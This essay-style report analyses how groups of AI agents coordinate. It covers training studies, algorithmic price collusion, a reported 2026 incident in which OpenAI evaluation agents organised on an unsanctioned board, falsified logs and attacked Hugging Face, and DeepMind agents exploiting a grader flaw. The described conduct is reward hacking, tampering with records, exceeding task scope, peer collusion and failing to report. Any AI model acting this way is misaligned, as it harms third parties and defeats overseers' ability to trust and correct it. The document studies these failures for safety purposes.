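Much of that advantage came from doing more work. When a single agent had to write as much text as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organisation had done better. Eight agents that worked separately, with another copy choosing the best answer, scored about the same on average. The organisation's main advantage was speed. By the researchers' standardised measure of time, it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote more, and a little over half as long as the eight separate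 agents.

It is also unclear whether the new roles caused the improvement during training. Lead roles became more common in software tasks, yet a full organisation scored lower than a single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks and only slightly higher on the third. Zarov and colleagues did not train organisations without the lead or review roles, which would have been the most direct test. Because every agent in a successful attempt gets the same credit, a role can spread just because it was present when a team did well.

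### Refusing to do harm but not reporting it

Zarov and colleagues tested the model in three safety scenarios at ten points during training, with 30 runs each time. In one, eight agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers came under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, the researchers had other agents urge the group to attack a service that hosts AI models in order to get credit for a task.

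No agent took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. The agents reported the problem to someone outside the group less often than they refused.

| Scenario | What the table counts | Step 50 | Lowest | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | runs with a report to an inspector | 100% | at most 7% from step 100 | at most 7% |
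| Falsified report | engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Reporting fell early and stayed low in the scenarios about taking control and the cyberattack. In the falsified report scenario, it recovered to 68% at step 190 before falling again, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% or more of the runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200. For the last three tests, the researchers used a different model for the agents urging the attack, so those results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

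Nearly all the agents stayed silent, which is different from dividing up roles. If each of eight agents had independently had a 10% chance of reporting the takeover, 57% of the runs would have contained a report. For only 7% of runs to contain one, each agent's chance would have had to be below 1%. Adding agents makes a report more likely only if their decisions are sufficiently independent, and these agents were copies of one model that could read each other's messages.

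Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but they stress that their experiments do not isolate the cause. They did not train a comparable model only on solo work, so the decline could come from the collective reward, the time pressure or reinforcement learning in general. The researchers based the scenarios on the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests do not establish that similar training explains the incidents of 2026.

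### Who volunteers?

Another experiment is close to a real version of the inspector game's central problem. Eight agents played a crew with too little air. Two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive, and any further volunteer would die without saving anyone.

The agents became better at avoiding surplus volunteers, and unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. Until step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs, but at step 200 the group failed in two of the 30 runs. In both, the agents drew lots, most of those picked declined to go, and nobody replaced them. One agent offered to leave "if the group thinks I should" but had not left when the air ran out.

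An agent chosen by a shared draw might also refuse the unfavorable role in the inspector game. In the tests Zarov and colleagues report from across training, between 61% and 77% of the agents picked by the lottery complied. These agents had trained together on a collective reward and could talk, which should make such an arrangement easier than it would be for agents that have separate interests and cannot talk.

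### The graders the organisations faced

None of the games in the earlier studies included a check that dividing roles could defeat. Cleanup came closest, since agents could punish each other with a beam, but they rarely did. In Avalon-M1's training, however, programs and language models graded the organisations' work, and agents got past some of these checks. One task was to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. An agent instead stored the expected results of known test programs in a table, and scored 1,247 points when the best honest attempt had scored 289.

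The growing number of reviewers might not prevent this. A reviewer receives the same collective reward as the agent whose work it checks, so training encourages it to find mistakes that lower the score, but not tricks that raise it. The researchers found such tricks by auditing the training records, and repaired the tasks as they went. They attribute the compiler trick to one agent, and they sorted the problems by method, not by how agents had shared the work. Their audits therefore do not show whether the roles that improved an organisation's honest work also helped it get past a grader.

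## Can independent agents defeat a rule without any agreement?

Most of the trained agents described so far shared a reward with their teammates. Competing sellers don't, because each can gain by taking customers from the others. Competition law relies on this rivalry. It generally forbids competitors to agree on prices but lets each set its own. If pricing algorithms keep prices high through tacit collusion, which involves no agreement, they produce the outcome the rule exists to prevent without breaking it.

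### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round. Each earns 4 if both choose the high price and 2 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each seller earns more by choosing the low price, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that whenever one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next T rounds and then return to the high one. The seller that cuts gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of the price war. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of 1 earned a round later. Undercutting then does not pay if

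δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1.

| Length of the price war | Smallest δ that deters undercutting |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 |
| 3 rounds | 0.54 |
| forever | 0.50 |

A short price war is therefore enough if the sellers care about future profits. Neither seller can gain by ending the war early, because each does best by charging a low price while the other does.

The sellers also have to notice price cuts quickly. If δ is 0.95, a two-round price war costs the seller that cut its price about 3.7, more than the 2 it gained from the cut. If its rival takes three rounds to notice, the seller gains about 5.7 before the war starts, and the war costs it only about 3.3.

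### How learning algorithms arrive at price wars

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

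new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation),

where α determines how fast it learns. In the main experiment there were two sellers and 15 possible prices. Each algorithm observed both prices from the previous round and its own profit, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, and then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

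A price cut raises profit in the current round, but the rival may then charge less too. If profits are then poor, the update lowers the algorithm's estimate of the value of cutting its price. Two algorithms can therefore learn not to undercut each other without any instruction to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the level a monopolist owning all the sellers would reach. Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms averaged between 70% and 90%. In one representative setting, the average was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

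The researchers then forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price by about 13%. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut made the first algorithm worse off.

These algorithms were not dividing roles, even though they often behaved differently. In 37% of the sessions with the representative setting, the two algorithms settled on constant but different prices. Those pairs earned about as much as pairs that charged the same price, so the difference did not contribute to the result.

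### Slow learning and poor exploration

With settings in the middle of the range, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites the sceptics Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), among other sources, for two practical objections, that training takes a long time and costs a lot, and that competitors could easily exploit the algorithms.

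Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that even a clever opponent could gain little from exploiting the trained algorithms. They leave open whether an opponent could exploit the algorithms during training. A firm could avoid that risk by training its algorithm in a simulation, but simulated rivals may behave differently from real ones.

Abada and Lambin raise a different objection, that high prices can result from poor exploration. An algorithm that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that a lower price would earn more. Two such algorithms could get stuck at high prices without any threat of a price war, and a competitor with better software could undercut them.

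Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that poor exploration was not the main cause of high prices among their own algorithms. They also tested algorithms with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, and short-sighted ones, which have little reason to avoid a price war. Poor exploration should have led these algorithms to charge high prices too, but their profits stayed close to the competitive level. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, however, algorithms without memory restricted their output even more than those with memory. Abada and Lambin are therefore probably right that poor exploration explains the high prices of some algorithms, and we cannot tell from high prices alone which explanation applies.

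### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, so pricing software can monitor every nearby competitor. The researchers did not know which stations used such software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals.

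Adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. In a summary that appeared before the study was published, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase at about 15%. In the small markets where every station had adopted, margins rose almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

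This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, because better forecasting should also help a station without competitors. After every station in a market had adopted, stations also became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. That is consistent with learned price wars.

The evidence is still indirect. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. They also do not know whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, the supplier could have coordinated them by collecting data from all its customers, and they would not have been acting independently.

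Pricing software can also work against a cartel. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes that in some theoretical models, better demand forecasts give firms a reason to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period because they can start setting prices from written instructions. Fish and colleagues tested this with two sellers, each using its own copy of GPT-4, over 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a computer.

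The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both gave the highest long-run profit as the goal. One also included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both sets, and profits came close to those of a monopoly with the set that included the warning.

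To test whether concern about price wars contributed, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced prices, but these effects are small compared with the total increase. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

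In theory, sellers who care less about future profits undercut rivals more. Yet when the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, average prices hardly changed. The instruction did not specify how strong this preference should be, so this is only a weak test of the theory.

The result also held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

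In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one proposed negotiating roles in the first round, offering to "coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

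Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence is weaker for the version without channels. Identical sellers that compete fiercely should also end up charging the same price, though a low one, and copies of one model tend to make similar choices. Establishing collusion would require knowing how far prices exceeded costs and what happened after a price cut, and Anthropic's account of that version gives neither.

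The board is at least a medium for traces, since a seller has to post a price for its customers anyway.

### Whether this is collusion

Economists disagree about what to call these outcomes. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price high. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, which covers any above-competitive prices that learning algorithms produce without human design. Three of those four also wrote the sceptical papers, so a researcher can doubt the evidence for punishment strategies and still use the word "collusion".

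Brown and MacKay argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that software can also raise prices through what they consider competition. In their model, a firm's software can change prices more often than its rivals can, and commits the firm to a rule for responding to them. All firms may then charge more, even if only one has the faster software. The German evidence does not fit that last case well, since margins in small markets did not rise when only some stations adopted pricing software. But Brown and MacKay also show that prices can reach collusive levels when every firm has fast software, which could explain the German results without learned punishments.

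Customers pay the same price under either explanation, but the remedy may differ. If high prices depend on algorithms punishing price cuts, regulators could look for that response. Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms before firms use them, by simulating a competitor's price cut and observing the reaction. Algorithms are easier to test this way than people, whose pricing rules exist only in their heads. The test might miss the cause if prices are high because the algorithms respond quickly or explore poorly.

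Language models make testing harder because small changes in their instructions can alter prices. Asking the model does not help much either. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a merchant into collusion. Firms may still be responsible for finding out. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told a 2026 conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

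### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* with pairs of agents based on the same model. Each agent ran a firm that could sell two products, and decided how much of each to produce over 50 rounds. If the firms together produced Q units of a product, its price was 100 − Q/2. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its competitor's costs were reversed. In another version, every unit cost 50.

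The table gives each firm's profit per round under each arrangement, calculated from the rules with output set at the most profitable level for that arrangement.

| Arrangement | All costs equal | Each firm cheaper at one product |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 1,111 | 1,444 |
| Both sell equal, limited amounts of each | 1,250 | 1,513 |
| Each firm sells only one product | 1,250 | 1,800 |

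When costs are equal, the firms earn no more by dividing the products than they can by limiting their output in the same way, so the heterogeneity gain is zero. When costs differ, dividing the products earns each firm about 288 more than the best arrangement in which they act alike. The firms can also use the cost differences to work out who should take which product, so the symmetry-breaking problem is solved.

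The division is also more stable when the firms have different costs. A firm that enters its competitor's product gains at most 200 in the first round, but loses 356 in each later round if the two go back to competing. One round of competition is enough to deter it if δ is at least 0.57. When costs are equal, the firm gains 313 by entering and loses only 139 in each round of competition, so deterring it takes at least three rounds.

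The agents could not exchange messages. Each saw prices and its own quantities, market shares and profits for the last 15 rounds, but not its competitor's costs or profits. It could use its own sales and market share to work out how much its competitor had sold.

In one run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each firm became the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, was 73% of its competitive level. Complete division at the most profitable output would have reduced it to 67%. Many of the six models tested divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers. Some of the others may simply have specialised in what they could make more cheaply, which is normal in a competitive market.

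The experiment is good evidence that language models can take on different roles without communicating, but weaker evidence that the threat of retaliation keeps them in those roles. Lin and colleagues say that agents never returned to a product they had abandoned, and infer that the agents understood that returning would provoke the competitor. But they also print notes in which a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considers returning to an abandoned product. Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts and observed the response, but Lin and colleagues did not run a similar test by forcing an agent to return to a product.

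The prompt also told the agents that producing very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if this raised profits, which made specialising an obvious option. Older algorithms have reached similar outcomes without a written hint. According to Fish and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza found that Q-learning bidders in an auction of several items can divide the market between them.

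### Taking turns to win

When only one item is sold at a time, bidders can take turns winning. In each round, one bids to win while the others hold back. Cartel investigators call this bid rotation.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10, and the seller accepts any bid of at least 2. If they compete, the price rises to about 10 and neither earns anything. If they take turns, each earns 8 every second round. The bidder holding back could instead bid slightly more than 2 and earn almost 8 at once. If the two then compete forever, that bidder loses future turns worth 8δ + 8δ³ + 8δ⁵ + …, where δ is the value of earning 1 in the next round rather than now. Waiting is therefore better if δ is at least 0.62. With five bidders, δ has to be at least 0.86, because each waits longer for its turn.

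The bidders can take turns winning without agreeing on an order in advance. If they tie in the first round and the seller picks the winner at random, they can use the result to decide whose turn is next. With two bidders, the last winner can hold back. In a larger group, whoever has waited longest can go next, provided they all settle on the same rule.

Strict rotation is wasteful if the item's value to each bidder changes, because the bidder whose turn it is may hardly want the item. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004) showed that bidders in repeated auctions can do better than strict rotation even when they know only their own values, cannot communicate, and see who won but not what the others bid. This is a theorem about what rational bidders could sustain, so it does not establish that AI agents would learn to do it.

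Fish and colleagues tested language models in an auction with two bidders that valued the item equally. After each round, a bidder learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when they stressed that higher bids win more often. Two bidders that cooperated perfectly could earn up to 50% each. These averages do not show whether the bidders took turns.

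### From prices to inspected conduct

Agents took different roles in only some of the studies, but in every study they could observe something about what their competitors had done.

| Study | What each agent could observe | Different parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | all prices in the last round | not needed |
| Assad and colleagues | competitors' public prices | not needed |
| Fish and colleagues, pricing | all prices in the last 100 rounds | not needed |
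| Anthropic, without channels | a public listings board | not needed |
| Lin and colleagues | prices and its own market shares | yes |
| Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn | who won each auction | yes, in theory |

An overseer might therefore try to stop tacit coordination by hiding each agent's actions from the others. This could help, but Lin and colleagues cite work in which pricing algorithms colluded without access to their competitors' prices. Profits and sales can carry some of the same information.

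The absence of an agreement matters less for a check that inspects conduct directly than for a competition authority. A monitor can block an agent from deleting a log without determining whether another agent suggested the deletion. In the inspector game, the exposed step is a breach whether or not the agents agreed on who would take it, so the lack of an agreement does not protect the agent that takes it.

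Dividing a market is more relevant to such a check than matching prices, because what each participant does can look harmless. A firm may stop selling an unprofitable product, and a bidder may decide not to bid. Each action by the two agents that together paid a false invoice also looked harmless. Matching prices has no counterpart there, since two agents that both request payments cannot get one approved.

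The pricing results also depend on conditions that a check may not provide. A slightly higher price can bring slightly more profit, so sellers can move towards a collusive outcome in small steps and lose only a little money when an attempt fails. A check that rejects an action outright gives agents less to learn from, but an automated grader that scores thousands of attempts in training is much more like a market.

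Pricing is the harder case for the agents in another respect. Each seller has an incentive to undercut the others, so the arrangement must make undercutting unprofitable. Agents that share a reward have no such incentive and only need to settle who does what.

Competing sellers also belong to different firms, which cannot read each other's logs. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A company that runs all the agents can compare their records, whereas a competition authority can usually do so only after it has begun to investigate.

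## What happened when groups of AI agents faced an automated grader?

OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so investigators could compare the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues (two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research) examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

### The task and the grader

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received software with a specific weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An automated grader then scored the result. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, some of which could run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

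ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to reach the flag.

Agents that made contact soon worked out how to obtain the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI's version checked only the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents carried on for days after they had the right answer.

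Most of their joint work was therefore an attempt to deceive a grader that did not exist. They tried to substitute easier versions of the software, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn there how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and some private data, but by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the imagined grader.

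### From traces to messages

The agents first noticed each other through traces left in a shared service that they all used to install software. Some of them saw what others had requested from it. One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, created entries in the service to find out what it could do there. About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible and realised that other agents could read the names of its entries. It then posted a message asking for ideas.

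Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all the later organisation relied on explicit communication, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents can divide complicated work without it.

Some similarities between the agents did arise without messages. About five hours earlier, others had set up a different board that PHASEONE10841 did not know about. Two agents also came up with the idea of a personal mailbox separately. Nobody used the first agent's version, but others saw the second agent's and copied it. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

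### Who did what

The most prominent coordinator called itself PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace a part that OpenAI redacted. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, and it took over the earlier agent's notes. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July.

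Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Receiving one assignment doesn't mean an agent spent most of its time following orders.

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information that only the others could use. An agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not find out how the grader handled that answer. Several agents therefore set up scripts meant to send information about the grader to the board after they had stopped, even though a mistake could make them fail their tasks. The group gained from dividing roles, because no agent could have run this experiment alone.

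| Role | What the agent did | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | chose projects and assigned work | a large budget and an earlier agent's notes |
| Intermediary | took on an assignment and passed parts of it on | an assignment from another agent |
| Recruiter | persuaded others to run risky experiments | a long run |
| Test subject | risked its own task to inform the others | usually little budget left, or little hope of passing |

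The last column fits the theory that copies of a model can use small differences in context to settle into different roles. OpenAI created some of these differences by giving the agents different tasks and budgets, but it did not assign the roles.

In the inspector game, an agent may refuse the exposed role if it alone is penalized. The OpenAI agents each had their own task to pass, yet many accepted a similar risk. Recruiters made this easier by looking for agents with little to lose. Some agents called themselves "poisoned" because they had already seen the flag and assumed the grader would fail them. One of them had promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent considered the budget it would give up, but decided that "continuity and fairness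 says go".

Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed the reporting scripts set one up for itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it thought the risk outweighed the benefit.

The evidence for lasting roles is strongest for the coordinators. A test subject usually did its job once, and some crashed or ended their own runs in doing so. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack on Hugging Face. They often specialised in "lanes" of the attack, and new coordinators assigned some of these lanes, but it is unclear how long the agents stayed in them.

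Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They included all 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but so many other agents had also stopped that the drop doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators.

### Shared rules and conflicts

The agents developed rules for using shared resources. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and they named owners for particular jobs. In one case, a file disappeared that only its owner was supposed to change, and the owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

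The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that an agent was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests".

On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice too.

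Agents could also use a veto to enforce an ethical limit, though a strangely narrow one. While their group was breaking into other companies' systems, one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

### Why the agents worked together

Impossible tasks explain much of why agents came to the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. But while an impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, it doesn't necessarily give it a reason to work with others to do so.

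The shared belief about the grader provided that second reason. A method that fooled the grader would have helped every agent, whatever its task, and one agent's success would not have reduced another's chances. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as interested in the grader's code or other information about it, 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but 97 is far higher than the other two numbers.

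Neither explanation accounts for how readily agents accepted work from unfamiliar agents, but their training might. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. OpenAI sometimes lets models delegate work to other agents during training. A model that has learned to carry out another agent's instructions as a subagent may also follow instructions from an agent that has no authority over it.

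OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this kind of training. It also found that severe forms became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

Another possible explanation is that training directly encouraged the use of message boards. The model trained during a period when agents could already use an earlier unsanctioned board. On 12 May, for example, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking others to upload it. Such notes may sometimes have helped agents earn a reward. Comparing the model with a similar one trained only to work alone would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI has not described such a comparison.

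The agents also deferred to their peers. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined in.

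A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Training may have contributed to the lack of reporting, since external reporting also fell in two of Avalon-M1's three safety scenarios.

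Together, the impossible tasks and the mistaken belief about the grader explain the agents' goal. Training to collaborate is a plausible reason they organised so easily, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the reading agents were deliberately misleading.

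The transcripts are not completely reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they might have missed better-hidden ones.

The terms of access also limited the investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators could publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and had to paraphrase the rest. They could not run the internal model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, so the explanation of that depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

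Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledge considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outside investigators, but stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Outside criticism has focused on what OpenAI disclosed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, unlike the independent report. The complaint is fair because the agents' reasoning is important evidence about why they cooperated.

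### No live monitor

OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The incident therefore did not test whether a group of agents could get past a live monitor of their reasoning.

On 27 June, during an earlier evaluation, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

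OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company made this estimate after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the estimate is good evidence that the transcripts contained warning signs but weaker evidence about what a monitor would have caught at the time.

The incident is also an imperfect example of agents evading a check by dividing roles, because the agents divided roles to defeat a stricter grader than the one they faced. OpenAI's actual grader would have passed any agent that submitted its flag.

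### DeepMind's flawed grader

In an experiment by Google DeepMind, the grader was real and one agent could defeat it. The researchers asked 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). Agents could post on a public board and send private messages, and the system added every proof the grader accepted to a library that all of them could read.

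The agents solved 37 of the problems in just under an hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let worthless proofs pass. Other agents learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Number of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5 | hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
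| Whistleblowers | 24 | refused and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | kept working without noticing |

DeepMind's researchers describe these groups as emergent roles, but they don't form a division of labour, because the cheats did not need the whistleblowers and each cheat could exploit the flaw alone. A method of cheating spread through the group. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour also appeared in other independent runs.

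Competition was one reason some honest agents began to cheat. Each problem closed once an agent had solved it, so honest agents lost problems to cheating agents, which needed far less time. Some also saw that nobody had punished the cheating agents and decided that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. The OpenAI agents did not compete in this way, because one agent's pass did not prevent another from passing.

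The whistleblowers behaved very differently from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Of the 38 DeepMind agents that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it. One audited the library, warned three others privately and refused to continue until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and left the experiment. Several suggested repairs. The whistleblowers sent complaints through a feedback tool, but nobody was reading them during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or punish a cheat.

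DeepMind's agents had an obvious place to complain, and cheating directly harmed the honest ones. Both facts could explain why DeepMind's agents objected more often than OpenAI's. But DeepMind's agents also ran on a different model and faced a much less serious form of misconduct, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is only partly right. The first agent found the flaw on its own, but many of the others learned it from the library, so without a library there might have been much less cheating.

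### How a cheat spreads

A controlled experiment helps show why agents copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

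Approval accounts for part of this effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example. Among team agents given neither that statement nor an example, 4 of 68 cheated. The record also showed agents a working method. In another version, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat.

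The cheat's apparent author seems to matter less. All 84 agents copied a cheat that Vaid presented as a teammate's accepted work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but they worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a single warning, 20% of agents cheated when the example of cheating had no label, and 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. DeepMind's whistleblowers had the harder task because the library had already accepted the false proofs they were warning about.

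The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat being accepted.

Vaid's results fit the DeepMind case closely but the Hugging Face attack only loosely. OpenAI's agents had not seen the grader accept a cheat, so its approval cannot explain why they joined the attack. Vaid's experiment with networks of 256 agents, in which no submission carried a label, is a closer parallel. In that experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A peer's example can therefore be enough to prompt cheating, although these agents only had to copy a method, not accept a role.

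### A board on a German wiki

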